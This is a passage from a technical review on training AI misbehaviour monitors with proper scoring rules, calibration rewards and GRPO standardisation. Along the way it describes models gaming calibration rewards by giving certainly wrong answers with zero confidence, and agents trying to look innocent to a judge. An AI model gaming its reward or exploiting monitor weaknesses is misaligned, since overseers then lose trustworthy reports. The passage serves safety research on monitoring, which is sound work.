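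Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used the same averaging to design rewards for question answering. They had first tried stating the cut-off in the prompt, but the model didn't adjust to it. The cut-off t is the confidence a model needs before it answers instead of abstaining. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. If q is the model's stated confidence, averaging evenly over t gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This reward equals one point for being right plus the Brier reward for the confidence. If the average instead uses weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), truncated near 0 and 1, it gives a clipped log-loss reward.

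### Putting the weight where the alarm will be

Brier gives all cut-offs equal weight, while log-loss gives the most weight to cut-offs near 0 and 1, and that weight grows without limit as they approach 0 or 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the two can therefore rank forecasting methods differently. A team that knows roughly where its alarm cut-off will lie has a reason to prefer a rule that puts the weight there, although *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to another in general.

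One way is to average only over a plausible range of cut-offs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) derives versions of Brier and log-loss that do this. Flores and colleagues were responding to a complaint from medicine that the ordinary Brier score averages over cut-offs no clinician would use, when the relevant range for a biopsy might be 5% to 20%. (Their statement of the Brier result omits a factor of two, which changes the scale but not which reported score is best.) They meant these versions for evaluating finished models. As a training reward, a limited range brings back the flat stretches. If the range were 0.1 to 0.4, scores of 0.5 and 0.95 would earn the same reward.

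Buja and colleagues offer a smoother option, a family of weights of the form

w(t) = t^(α − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1).

Setting α and β to 0 gives log-loss, and setting both to 1 gives half the Brier loss. Larger values concentrate the weight around α/(α + β), and in the limit the rule becomes a thresholded loss at that point. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes the same limit for systems that accept or reject a candidate. A single spike of weight represents one application with one pair of error penalties, and several represent a mix of applications.

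Suppose a team expects to raise alarms at about 0.2 and chooses α = 2 and β = 8. About 70% of the weight then lies between 0.1 and 0.4, compared with 30% under Brier. The weight is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so the reward is still strictly proper. The table shows what two errors would add to the expected loss, after scaling the tailored reward to the same total weight as Brier:

| Error | Brier | Tailored to 0.2 |
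|---|---|---|
| Writing 0.10 for a deletion (truth 0.30) | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Writing 0.75 for a token upload (truth 0.95) | 0.04 | 0.00004 |

The tailored reward triples the penalty for an error that would stop the alarm from going off, and barely penalizes one that wouldn't. That works well for a team that only needs the alarm but poorly for one that reviews the most suspicious transcripts first, because the monitor has almost no incentive to rank an upload at 0.95 above something at 0.75. It also ties the monitor to the current cut-off, which weakens the main argument for training the monitor to report a probability.

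How much tailoring the reward helps depends on the monitor. If a monitor could learn the right probability for every transcript, all strictly proper rewards would lead it to the same scores and the weights wouldn't matter. When it can't, the weights affect where its errors fall. Buja and colleagues therefore expect the largest gains for simple models, such as linear ones, and smaller gains for flexible ones. They also warn that log-loss can lead a simple model to classify badly at both extremes of probability because it puts heavy weight on both. A language model is very flexible, which suggests a small gain, but a monitor trained on a few thousand transcripts may still be far from the best possible scores. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes asymmetric weights for medical risk models, where one kind of error can also do more harm than the other. Whether such weights would help a monitor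 is an open question.

### A bare score, or a verdict with a confidence

A monitor can report its suspicion as a bare score, such as "suspicion: 0.30", or as a verdict with its confidence in that verdict, such as "benign, 0.70". Most experiments on question answering use something like the second format, because confidence has to be about a particular answer.

A monitor can report a verdict with a confidence ("benign, 0.70") or a single suspicion score (0.30). The two formats carry the same information, and each scoring rule, Brier or log-loss, gives them the same loss. If the transcript turns out to be misbehaviour, the Brier loss is 0.70² = 0.49 for the first and (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 for the second.

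But the second format gives the monitor two ways to report the same belief. "Benign, 0.70" and "misbehaviour, 0.30" both mean a suspicion of 0.30, and a reward that grades only the confidence is the same for both. A team that read only the verdicts would treat the two reports as opposites. Developers who use this format therefore need to add a reward for a correct verdict.

If a monitor outputs only a score, a program can derive the verdict by comparing the score with a cut-off, so the score and verdict can't conflict. A bonus for a correct verdict at a cut-off of 0.5 is then a thresholded reward. Adding it to the Brier reward keeps the total strictly proper and puts extra weight on the 0.5 cut-off. If the alarm will trigger at 0.2, the extra weight should be at 0.2 instead, with penalties for misses and false alarms that match that cut-off.

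The verdict format also makes it harder to see which transcripts cross the alarm threshold. A team that raises alarms at a suspicion of 0.2 should review a transcript marked "benign, 0.70", because its suspicion score is 0.30. A reward tailored to suspicion scores near 0.2 will emphasise the wrong range if the developer applies it directly to the confidence, because a suspicion of 0.2 corresponds to a confidence of 0.8 in "benign" but 0.2 in "misbehaviour". Converting every answer to a suspicion score before grading avoids this.

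### When a reward pays for wrong answers

When a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, a calibration reward can encourage wrong answers, because the easiest way to be perfectly calibrated is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues prevent this in RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Their reward is one point for a correct answer plus the Brier reward for the stated confidence q:

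reward = correct − (q − correct)², where "correct" is 1 or 0.

Their Theorem 1 has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals the answer's true chance of being right. If q is set this way for every answer, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The first part holds because the point for correctness doesn't depend on q, so q affects only the Brier term, which is a proper scoring rule. For the second, let a be the chance that the answer is right. When q = a, the point is worth a on average and the expected Brier loss is a(1 − a), so the expected reward is a − a(1 − a) = a², which increases with a.

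The proof covers other scoring rules too. Suppose a correct answer earns λ points, and write S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) for the loss on a right and a wrong answer. As a rises, the expected reward of an honest answer changes at the rate

λ − [S(a, 1) − S(a, 0)].

The bracket is the extra calibration loss when the answer is right rather than wrong. It is large for an unlikely answer because the model has stated a low confidence. The bonus λ must be at least as large as the bracket for every a. With Brier, the bracket is 1 − 2a, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. With log-loss, it is ln((1 − a)/a), which grows without limit as a approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough and the theorem needs a bounded score.

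The next table gives the expected reward of an answer with an honest confidence:

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Brier + 1 point | Brier + 2 points | Log-loss + 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 | 0.57 |

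If a model gets one point for a correct answer and its confidence is scored with log-loss, giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence earns more reward on average than an honest attempt, unless the attempt has at least about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues saw a model exploit this in a toy task, but not in ordinary question answering.

Clipping bounds log-loss, so the theorem holds again if the bonus for a correct answer is large enough. With ε = 0.01, the bracket can reach ln 99, or about 4.6, so the bonus must be at least that large. The clipped reward that Wu and colleagues derived includes a bonus of exactly the required size, because they started from an average that already rewarded correct answers.

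Che and colleagues study the same problem in training. Their Proposition 9 considers a Brier reward plus α points for a correct answer. If the model reports its confidence honestly, the slope of its expected reward with respect to a, the probability that its answer is right, is α − 1 + 2a. Without the bonus, the slope is 2a − 1, which is negative whenever a is below one half. On hard questions, the model therefore earns more by making its answers worse and honestly reporting that they are bad. This is the climb from −0.25 back to 0 in the "Brier alone" column.

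Che and colleagues conclude that α must be greater than 1, whereas Damani and colleagues prove that α = 1 is enough. Both are right, because their requirements differ. With α = 1, the best answer has the highest reward, but the slope of the reward with respect to a is 2a, which vanishes as a approaches 0. A model that has settled on hopeless answers with zero confidence therefore gains almost no reward from slightly better ones. With α = 2, the value Che and colleagues used in their experiments, the slope is always at least 1. The difference matters most for questions the model almost always gets wrong.

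### The problem mostly disappears with two verdicts

A monitor that only chooses between "misbehaviour" and "benign" is in a safer position. The following derivation from the formulas above is new, not a theorem from either group.

The verdict "misbehaviour" is right with probability p and "benign" with probability 1 − p. If the confidences are honest, the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) for both, because swapping p and 1 − p changes nothing. The expected log-loss is also equal for both. The calibration part of the reward therefore has no preference between the verdicts, and only the bonus separates them. With λ points for a correct verdict, the expected rewards for a deletion are:

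| Answer | With Brier | With log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Benign", 0.70 | 0.70λ − 0.21 | 0.70λ − 0.61 |
| "Misbehaviour", 0.30 | 0.30λ − 0.21 | 0.30λ − 0.61 |

Any λ above zero selects the better verdict, even with unclipped log-loss, because "misbehaviour" beats "benign" by λ(2p − 1), which is positive exactly when p is above one half. The trick with a certainly wrong answer fails because a monitor that can't identify which of two verdicts is right can't identify the wrong one either. A monitor that could identify it could write the wrong verdict with confidence 0, but converting that to a suspicion score would give the correct number.

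Proposition 9 no longer applies here, for the same reason. With no bonus, the two verdicts tie, so the monitor gains nothing by choosing the worse one. It still gains from reading the transcript more carefully, since better evidence moves p towards 0 or 1 and lowers the expected loss for both verdicts.

The argument depends on there being exactly two possible verdicts. Suppose the monitor may also write "unclear" and the grading program counts that as wrong. Then "unclear, 0" is perfectly calibrated, because the verdict is certain to be marked wrong, and it earns 0. With log-loss and one point for correctness, "benign, 0.70" earns only 0.09 on average, and a verdict on an evenly balanced transcript earns −0.19, so the monitor would do better to write "unclear" on the hardest cases. The program should reject any verdict other than the two, or the developer should give abstention its own reward.

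The problem also returns when a monitor must name one of many kinds of misbehaviour, as it must under the StepGuard reward. Suppose a transcript shows an agent tampering with files, and the most likely of ten categories has a 35% chance of being correct. Honestly naming that category with 35% confidence earns an average of −0.23 with Brier alone and −0.30 with log-loss plus one point for a correct category. The monitor does better under both by naming a category that obviously doesn't apply, such as an unauthorized purchase, with confidence 0, which earns 0. Brier plus one point still favours the honest answer, but only by 0.12.

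A developer could avoid the choice by asking the monitor for a probability for every category and scoring the whole list. Shao and colleagues give Brier and log scores for such lists, and both remain strictly proper. Damani and colleagues note that listing every possible answer is generally impractical for open-ended questions, but a monitor can list ten categories on one line. The monitor could then report its suspicion score and its category probabilities separately, and the developer could grade each with a proper rule and no correctness bonus.

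## What happened when proper scores replaced right-or-wrong rewards?

In question answering, proper scores have cut calibration error sharply, usually with little loss of accuracy. Their effect on ranking, meaning how well the model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, varies much more between experiments.

### How far calibration error fell

Damani and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs, only two of which contain the evidence. The researchers removed neither, one or both of those two, each for a third of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. One copy of the model received a point for each right answer and no other reward. Another was trained with RLCR, which adds the Brier reward for a confidence the model writes after its answer. They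 repeated the comparison with 15,000 mathematics problems.

They also used ordinary supervised training to train two separate classifiers for each subject, one with log-loss and the other with the Brier score. Each classifier reads the question and the solution that the right-or-wrong model wrote, and outputs the probability that the solution is right.

The table gives ECE and then AUROC. "New tasks" are averages over datasets from outside the training subject.

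| Training | HotpotQA | New tasks after HotpotQA | Mathematics | New tasks after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.47 | 0.49 / 0.52 |
| RLCR | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.25 / 0.60 |
| Log-loss classifier | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.58 | 0.10 / 0.78 | 0.33 / 0.55 |
| Brier classifier | 0.09 / 0.65 | 0.33 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.78 | 0.27 / 0.57 |

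RLCR cost almost no accuracy. It scored 62.1% on HotpotQA against 63.0% for the right-or-wrong reward, and 72.7% against 72.9% on mathematics.

A model could achieve the fall in ECE on HotpotQA without learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The right-or-wrong model's ECE matched its error rate of 37%, as if it had written 100% after every answer. A model that was right 62% of the time and always wrote 62% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier loss of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. RLCR lowered the Brier loss from 0.37 to 0.21. A model could therefore get most of that drop by learning how often it is right, and only about 0.03 comes from learning which answers are right.

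Wu and colleagues saw a bigger gain of the second kind. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model had a Brier loss of 0.518. With the same reward as RLCR, the loss was 0.161, well below the 0.24 that a constant score would give, and accuracy rose from 36.1% to 39.5%. A smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.560 to 0.177. The right-or-wrong model was badly overconfident but already ranked its answers fairly well here, with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.902 under the RLCR reward.

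An RLCR model writes a short analysis of its own uncertainty before it states a confidence, so the analysis, rather than the reward, could have caused the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this by removing the analysis from the RLCR model and adding it to the right-or-wrong model. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its outputs shrank from 249 tokens to 113. With the analysis, the right-or-wrong model's ECE only fell from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. If monitors behave the same way, a monitor that has to check every action before the action runs could skip the analysis and stay fairly well calibrated.

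### When the model cannot change the answer

An RLCR model chooses both an answer and a confidence in it. A monitor chooses only its suspicion score, because nothing it writes changes whether the agent misbehaved. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a training setup closer to the monitor's situation. Llama-3-8B first answered a trivia question. The program then froze the answer, asked the model for a confidence from 0 to 10, and trained it only on that number, with a clipped log-loss reward.

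On TriviaQA, training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from the untrained model's 0.35 to 0.02 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A right-or-wrong reward could not have improved the confidence scores in this set-up, because the frozen answer earns the same reward whatever confidence follows it. Three other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters also improved a great deal but ended with higher ECEs, between 0.09 and 0.15.

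The same reward is ruinous when the model also picks the answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on HotpotQA questions with missing evidence. The table shows its accuracy in percent:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
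| Log-loss alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log-loss + 1 point | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier counted twice + 1 point | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier + 1 point (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |

The model learned to write answers like "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which are wrong but perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues had warned that a model might do this. When the bonus for a right answer was too small, the model gave up mostly on the harder questions, where an honest attempt brings the least reward. This doesn't always happen; on one of the mathematics datasets, accuracy fell by only two to six points under log-loss plus a one-point bonus.

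Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided the problem without a bonus, because their model could not swap its answer for a worse one. The same should hold for a monitor that outputs only a suspicion score.

### Supervised scorers and new tasks

The classifiers in the first table are the closest of these designs to a monitor, since each one judges a solution that another model wrote. On mathematics they matched RLCR's ECE and ranked solutions better. RLCR caught up in ranking when Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, which raised its AUROC on mathematics to 0.78, but its accuracy on new tasks dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

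On new tasks the classifiers fell behind, especially in ranking. Other experiments show a similar pattern:

- Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their method with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The probe had a slightly lower ECE on TriviaQA (0.019 against 0.023). On medical exam questions, its ECE was 0.21 against 0.11, and its AUROC 0.55 against 0.66.
- Wu and colleagues used a critic, the second network that the PPO algorithm trains to predict the reward. It learns by minimizing squared error, so it is in effect trained with the Brier loss. On BeyondAIME it had the best smoothed ECE of all their methods, 0.061. On factual questions, the figure was 0.665, against 0.459 for written confidences.

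Reinforcement learning on a written number seems to transfer better than supervised training of a separate output, although the number still transfers badly. On commonsense questions, the log-loss reward from *Rewarding Doubt* improved AUROC but left ECE almost unchanged, at 0.28 before training and 0.29 after.

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons for RLCR's advantage on new tasks. The model reasons about its uncertainty in writing, its confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy changes during training, and one network both solves the problem and scores the solution. A monitor can also reason in writing, but it doesn't do the agent's task itself, and its labels don't shift as it learns unless developers keep updating the agents it watches. Written reasoning can't be the full explanation, because *Rewarding Doubt* used none and its confidences still transferred better than the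 probe. A monitor trained by reinforcement learning may therefore have a smaller advantage over a supervised classifier than RLCR had. It is worth training the classifier too, since it takes less compute to train and may perform just as well.

### Log-loss or Brier?

These experiments don't settle which proper score is better. The two classifiers perform almost identically on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the log-loss classifier has the lower ECE after training on HotpotQA, while the Brier classifier has the lower ECE after training on mathematics.

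Wu and colleagues compared the Brier and clipped log-loss versions of their reward on two years of AIME competition problems. The Brier version was better calibrated, with a smoothed ECE of 0.032 and 0.077 for the two years, against 0.075 and 0.084 for log-loss. It also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of about 0.95 against 0.90. The log-loss version did better on a measure of how quickly wrong answers disappear, relative to right ones, as the cut-off rises, which fits its heavier weight on extreme cut-offs. Part of the difference between the versions may come from the training algorithm, because they trained the log-loss version with GRPO, where it was more stable, and the others with PPO.

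The weights seem to influence which way a model errs. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with several strictly proper rewards, some of which penalize overstated confidence more than understated confidence. One of these rewards is equivalent to a weight of 1/(1 − t) on the cut-off t. In general, the more a reward penalized overstatement, the less overconfident the model became. The exception was Qwen3-4B on one mathematics dataset, where many outputs had an invalid format. All strictly proper rewards have the same ideal solution, so this is evidence that trained models don't fully reach it, and that the weights matter when they don't.

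A monitor's developer might want the opposite tilt. Weights that fall as the cut-off rises would penalise understated suspicion more than overstated suspicion, which should push scores slightly upwards. This is an extrapolation from confidence in answers to suspicion scores, and the tilt is unlikely to be large.

### Scoring cases against one another

All the rewards so far grade each score against its own label. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) argue against this in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, because a team that accepts a model's most confident answers and sends the rest to a human mainly needs the scores in the right order. They argue that grading each case alone pushes scores towards 0 and 1, where they no longer show how cases compare.

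Their alternative, CARE, works like this:

1. The model answers 12 questions 32 times each and states a confidence every time, which gives a pool of 384 answers.
2. A program sorts the pool by confidence.
3. For each of seven error tolerances between 0 and 25%, the program finds the largest group of top answers whose error rate stays within the tolerance. The lowest confidence in that group is the threshold.
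4. Each answer earns the squared distance between its confidence and the threshold. The sign is positive for right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and negative otherwise.

Take ten invented answers, sorted by confidence:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

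With a tolerance of zero, the program can accept only the top three answers, so the threshold is 0.85. The wrong answer at 0.80 is below the threshold and earns 0.05², or 0.0025. With a tolerance of 20%, the program can accept the top six answers, which include one error, and the threshold drops to 0.60. That wrong answer is now above the threshold and loses 0.2², or 0.04.

CARE adds two small rewards for varied scores. One rewards scores in parts of the scale that few answers use, and the other rewards scores that few other answers share. CARE also keeps the point for a right answer and a small Brier term.

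Coverage at 5% error is the largest share of answers a team could accept with at most 5% of them wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, it rose from 0.8% under RLCR to 42.4% under CARE, while accuracy was 73.1% under both. After training on HotpotQA, coverage on new tasks rose from 12.3% to 23.6%.

The figure of 0.8% makes RLCR look worse than it is. RLCR models write round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, and a team has to accept or reject all the answers that share a score. If 0.9 is the highest score in use and 6% of the answers there are wrong, coverage at 5% error is zero. A model trained with the variety rewards and the Brier term but no coverage reward reached 16.3% coverage. But it ordered answers no better than RLCR overall. The error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was 19.3% for both, compared with 12.5% for full CARE. So part of CARE's gain in coverage comes from finer scores,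 but the coverage reward also improved the ordering.

The gain also depends on the set-up. Coverage at 5% error was zero with a pool of 32 answers and 28.7% with a pool of 2,304. With the smaller Gemma 4 E2B on mathematics, CARE's coverage was only 0.7% at 5% error, but it was 37.7% at 10% error, where RLCR's was zero.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach's explanation for RLCR's weakness is less convincing than their results. Individual labels do push a score towards 0 or 1, but under a proper score those pushes balance at the true probability. The RLCR scores they plotted also did not pile up at both ends, since most were high round numbers and very few were near zero. One of Damani and colleagues' supervised classifiers, whose loss also grades each case alone, reached 33.6% coverage at 5% error on mathematics. Its output is continuous, which suggests that much of RLCR's trouble on mathematics came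 from its coarse written numbers. Coarse numbers are a weaker explanation on HotpotQA, where the classifier reached only 14.2%, against 34.7% for RLCR and 74.7% for CARE.

### What CARE gives up

CARE's coverage reward isn't a proper score. If the threshold is fixed and an answer has a chance a of being right, the expected reward is (2a − 1) times the squared distance between the confidence and the threshold, counted as negative when the confidence is below the threshold. The expected reward is therefore highest at a confidence of 1 whenever a is more than one half, and at 0 whenever a is less than one half. An answer with a 55% chance of being right and one with a 95% chance would both do best at 1.

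The coverage reward alone therefore pulls scores to the extremes, the fault Rodriguez and Rohrbach find in other rewards. The variety rewards seem to prevent this. They make a score less rewarding when many answers share it, and the answers most likely to be right gain the most from a high score, so those answers get the highest scores. The ablations fit this account. Removing the reward for underused parts of the scale cut coverage at 5% error on mathematics from 42.4% to 20.1%, while removing the Brier term cut it only to 40.3%.

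The resulting scores give a ranking, so a team that needs probabilities has to convert them. For each method, Rodriguez and Rohrbach fitted a two-parameter, order-preserving curve using 500 to 1,000 labelled training examples. After that, CARE's ECE was still higher than RLCR's on the subject it had trained on, at 12.5% against 8.7% for mathematics and 8.0% against 1.9% for HotpotQA. On new tasks, CARE did as well as RLCR or better.

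For a monitor, the variety rewards would be a bigger problem. They favour scores spread evenly over the whole scale, which average about 0.5, but calibrated suspicion scores have to average the true rate of misbehaviour, perhaps 0.02. At that rate, nearly four in five pools of 12 transcripts would contain no misbehaviour, so developers would have to train on a mix with more of it. CARE might still suit a team that needs only a ranking, but any other team would have to recalibrate the scores first.

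### A calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a judge that, like a monitor, scores other models' work. The judge has about 26 billion parameters, reads a problem and a proposed solution, and gives the probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any text. The test provides weak evidence about training with proper scores, because they describe the judge's training only as "general decision making" and name no loss. In the last step, they used 1,024 labelled solutions by four other models to fit two parameters that shift and stretch the judge's output. They fitted these by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimizing log-loss, a proper score.

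They then froze the judge and used its probability as the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics. On 25,600 solutions from that run, the judge's ECE was 0.074. A second judge, built on the same base model and fitted in the same way, took its score from the probabilities of the answer options as next words, and its ECE was 0.141. Fitting two parameters afterwards was therefore not enough on its own to make a judge well calibrated.

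The better judge still became overconfident when the cases changed. On problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. Of the programs it scored above 0.9, 74% were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that the judge never runs the programs, so it can miss a rare input that breaks one. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled programs lowered the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

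### From right answers to misbehaviour

The main finding probably carries over to monitors, because checking a solution and checking an agent for misbehavior both mean answering a yes-or-no question about another system's output. Training a monitor with a proper score should make its suspicion scores far better calibrated than training it with a right-or-wrong reward, at least on transcripts like those it trained on. The differences between the two tasks mostly make the monitor's job harder.

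An agent may try to look innocent, but most of these experiments used solutions produced without any incentive to deceive. Agnihotri and Kapoor's training run comes closest to testing a judge under that incentive, because the small model received a higher reward whenever the judge overrated its work. The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps. That is encouraging, but the small model had little time to find a weakness and was far less capable than the judge. The judge also reads at most 8,192 tokens, and agents' transcripts can be much longer.

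In a long transcript, a reviewer also needs to know which action was suspicious, but developers may only have one label for the whole run. Wu and colleagues faced the same problem with mathematical solutions. Their model wrote a confidence for every step, and a program combined these into one number, which the Brier reward graded. If the program multiplies the confidences, they can all stay too high, since ten steps at 80% give 11% overall. If it takes the lowest one, a single step has to drop to 11% to give the same result. Training raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.617 to 0.741 with multiplication and to 0.788 with the minimum. For a monitor, the equivalent of the minimum would be to score the whole transcript by its most suspicious action.

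Their critic learned to predict the final result, and its value estimate fell when a solution ran into a contradiction, not at the earlier step that contained the mistake. A monitor that scores runs in progress but is trained only to predict their final labels might likewise react when the damage becomes visible, after the action that caused it.

The mix of cases will also change more between training and use for a monitor than it did in the main experiments, where models were right on roughly 40% to 75% of questions in both training and testing. Suppose a monitor trains on equal numbers of benign and misbehaving transcripts and is perfectly calibrated on them. If only 1% of transcripts in real use are misbehaviour, and they otherwise look the same, a transcript that scores 0.95 has only about a 16% chance of being misbehaviour. No proper score can prevent this, because proper scores reward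 the monitor for matching the frequencies in its training data.

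## Why can a proper reward still produce overconfident scores?

A proper reward determines which suspicion score earns the most on average, but not which score a trained monitor writes. The training algorithm transforms the rewards before it updates the monitor. One common transformation, GRPO's group standardisation, can push scores towards 0 or 1 even when the reward is strictly proper.

### One reward, four algorithms

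Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, held the reward fixed and changed only the algorithm. Their model reads a question whose yes-or-no answer is partly random and states the probability of "yes", with log-loss as the reward. They compared standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, with three methods that don't. The first was GRPO without that division. The second was RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs in its group, and the third was PPO, which compares it with a learned prediction of the reward.

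The first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. Bereket and Leskovec used a table of adjustable numbers instead of a language model to pick one of 99 scores, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. The table could represent the right score for every category, so any miscalibration had to come from the training method. In the second test, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell. The labels came from laboratory experiments, and the test covered genes the model hadn't trained on.

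The table gives ECE, AUROC and accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5:

| Test and measure | GRPO | GRPO without standardisation | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial questions, ECE | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Artificial questions, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Artificial questions, accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gene experiments, ECE | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Gene experiments, AUROC | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
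| Gene experiments, accuracy | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

On the artificial questions, standard GRPO gave the lowest available score to every category with a true rate below 0.5 and the highest to every category with a true rate above 0.5. Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the problem. AUROC fell because a category with a true rate of 0.55 now had the same score as one with a rate of 0.95.

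The gene result makes standard GRPO look somewhat worse than it would in practice. Bereket and Leskovec chose the best checkpoint for the other three methods. They used the same training step for GRPO to see where its predictions converged, although its reward on validation data had started to fall early. A developer who stopped training when that reward first fell would get better scores, but the method would still have been moving away from calibration.

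### Why the division causes overconfidence

A small example with the deletions, of which 30% are misbehaviour, shows what goes wrong. Suppose the monitor judges each of a hundred deletions eight times, and each time four judgments say 0.20 and four say 0.30. The table shows how much more the better of the two scores earns:

| | Log-loss | Brier | Either, after standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.30 on each guilty deletion | 0.405 | 0.15 | 2 |
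| Lead of 0.20 on each harmless deletion | 0.134 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Total lead of 0.30 over 30 guilty deletions | 12.2 | 4.5 | 60 |
| Total lead of 0.20 over 70 harmless deletions | 9.3 | 3.5 | 140 |

Guilty deletions are rarer, but under both proper scores each one counts three times as much, so the honest score of 0.30 earns the higher average reward. Standardisation divides each lead by the group's own standard deviation, which is also three times as large for a guilty deletion. Every lead becomes 2, which turns the proper score into a right-or-wrong reward where only the number of deletions on each side matters. Because innocent deletions are more common, the monitor moves towards 0.20, and it would then prefer 0.10 to 0.20 for the same reason.

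The same thing happens with any smooth, strictly proper score when a group's scores lie close together around some value s. The standard deviation of the rewards is then proportional to 1 − s for a guilty transcript and to s for a harmless one. Without the division, the upward push on the score is proportional to p(1 − s) and the downward push to (1 − p)s, so they balance at s = p. With the division, the pushes are proportional to p and 1 − p whatever s is, so the score falls to 0 if p is below one half and rises to 1 if p is above it.

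Bereket and Leskovec derive the general expression, in which each outcome's contribution to the update has its own divisor, and simulate it for a true probability of 0.7. When the model's scores are spread evenly across the scale, the standardised updates are nearly correct. Once the scores gather around 0.7, standardisation exaggerates the benefit of higher scores, increasingly so as the scores approach 1. Overconfidence therefore leads to more overconfidence, and early training can look healthy.

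In their appendix, they repeat the simulation with the Brier score and find the same pattern, but they didn't train a model with a Brier reward. They also tested PPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch of outputs can change the model, and found that it didn't harm calibration.

Question-answering experiments may understate the danger for monitors. When a model chooses its own answers, a group often contains both right and wrong ones, and one standard deviation covers both. A monitor's judgments of a transcript all share one label, so guilty and harmless transcripts always get separate divisors. (The same step can also erase the difference between a small and a large penalty for abstaining.)

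### The distortion can also flatten or shift scores

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of outcomes. Let q be an outcome's true probability, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's current forecasts would earn if that outcome happened. For very large groups, standardised training pushes the model toward probabilities proportional to q/σ instead of q. The two agree only if σ is the same for every outcome.

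If a monitor's scores for deletions cluster around the honest value of 0.30, the formula gives a target of about 0.16. If they cluster around 0.70, the target is 0.50, which is less confident than the honest value. But as the scores fall, the target falls too, eventually passing 0.30 on its way to 0.

With more outcomes, the distortion can change which one is ranked most likely. Suppose three kinds of misbehaviour have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the standard deviation of the rewards is twice as large for the first as for the other two. The target becomes 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so the second kind now ranks above the first. Ye and colleagues show that standardisation always sharpens a forecast or leaves it unchanged if the likelier outcomes have the smaller standard deviations. Without that condition, it may sharpen the forecast, flatten it or leave it unchanged.

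They also supply the training test with Brier that was missing. Their agent, built on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, searches dated news articles and gives a probability for each outcome of a real event. Four training runs differed only in the reward and in whether they used standardisation. The table gives the Brier loss on new events, summed over all outcomes, so that it ranges from 0 to 2:

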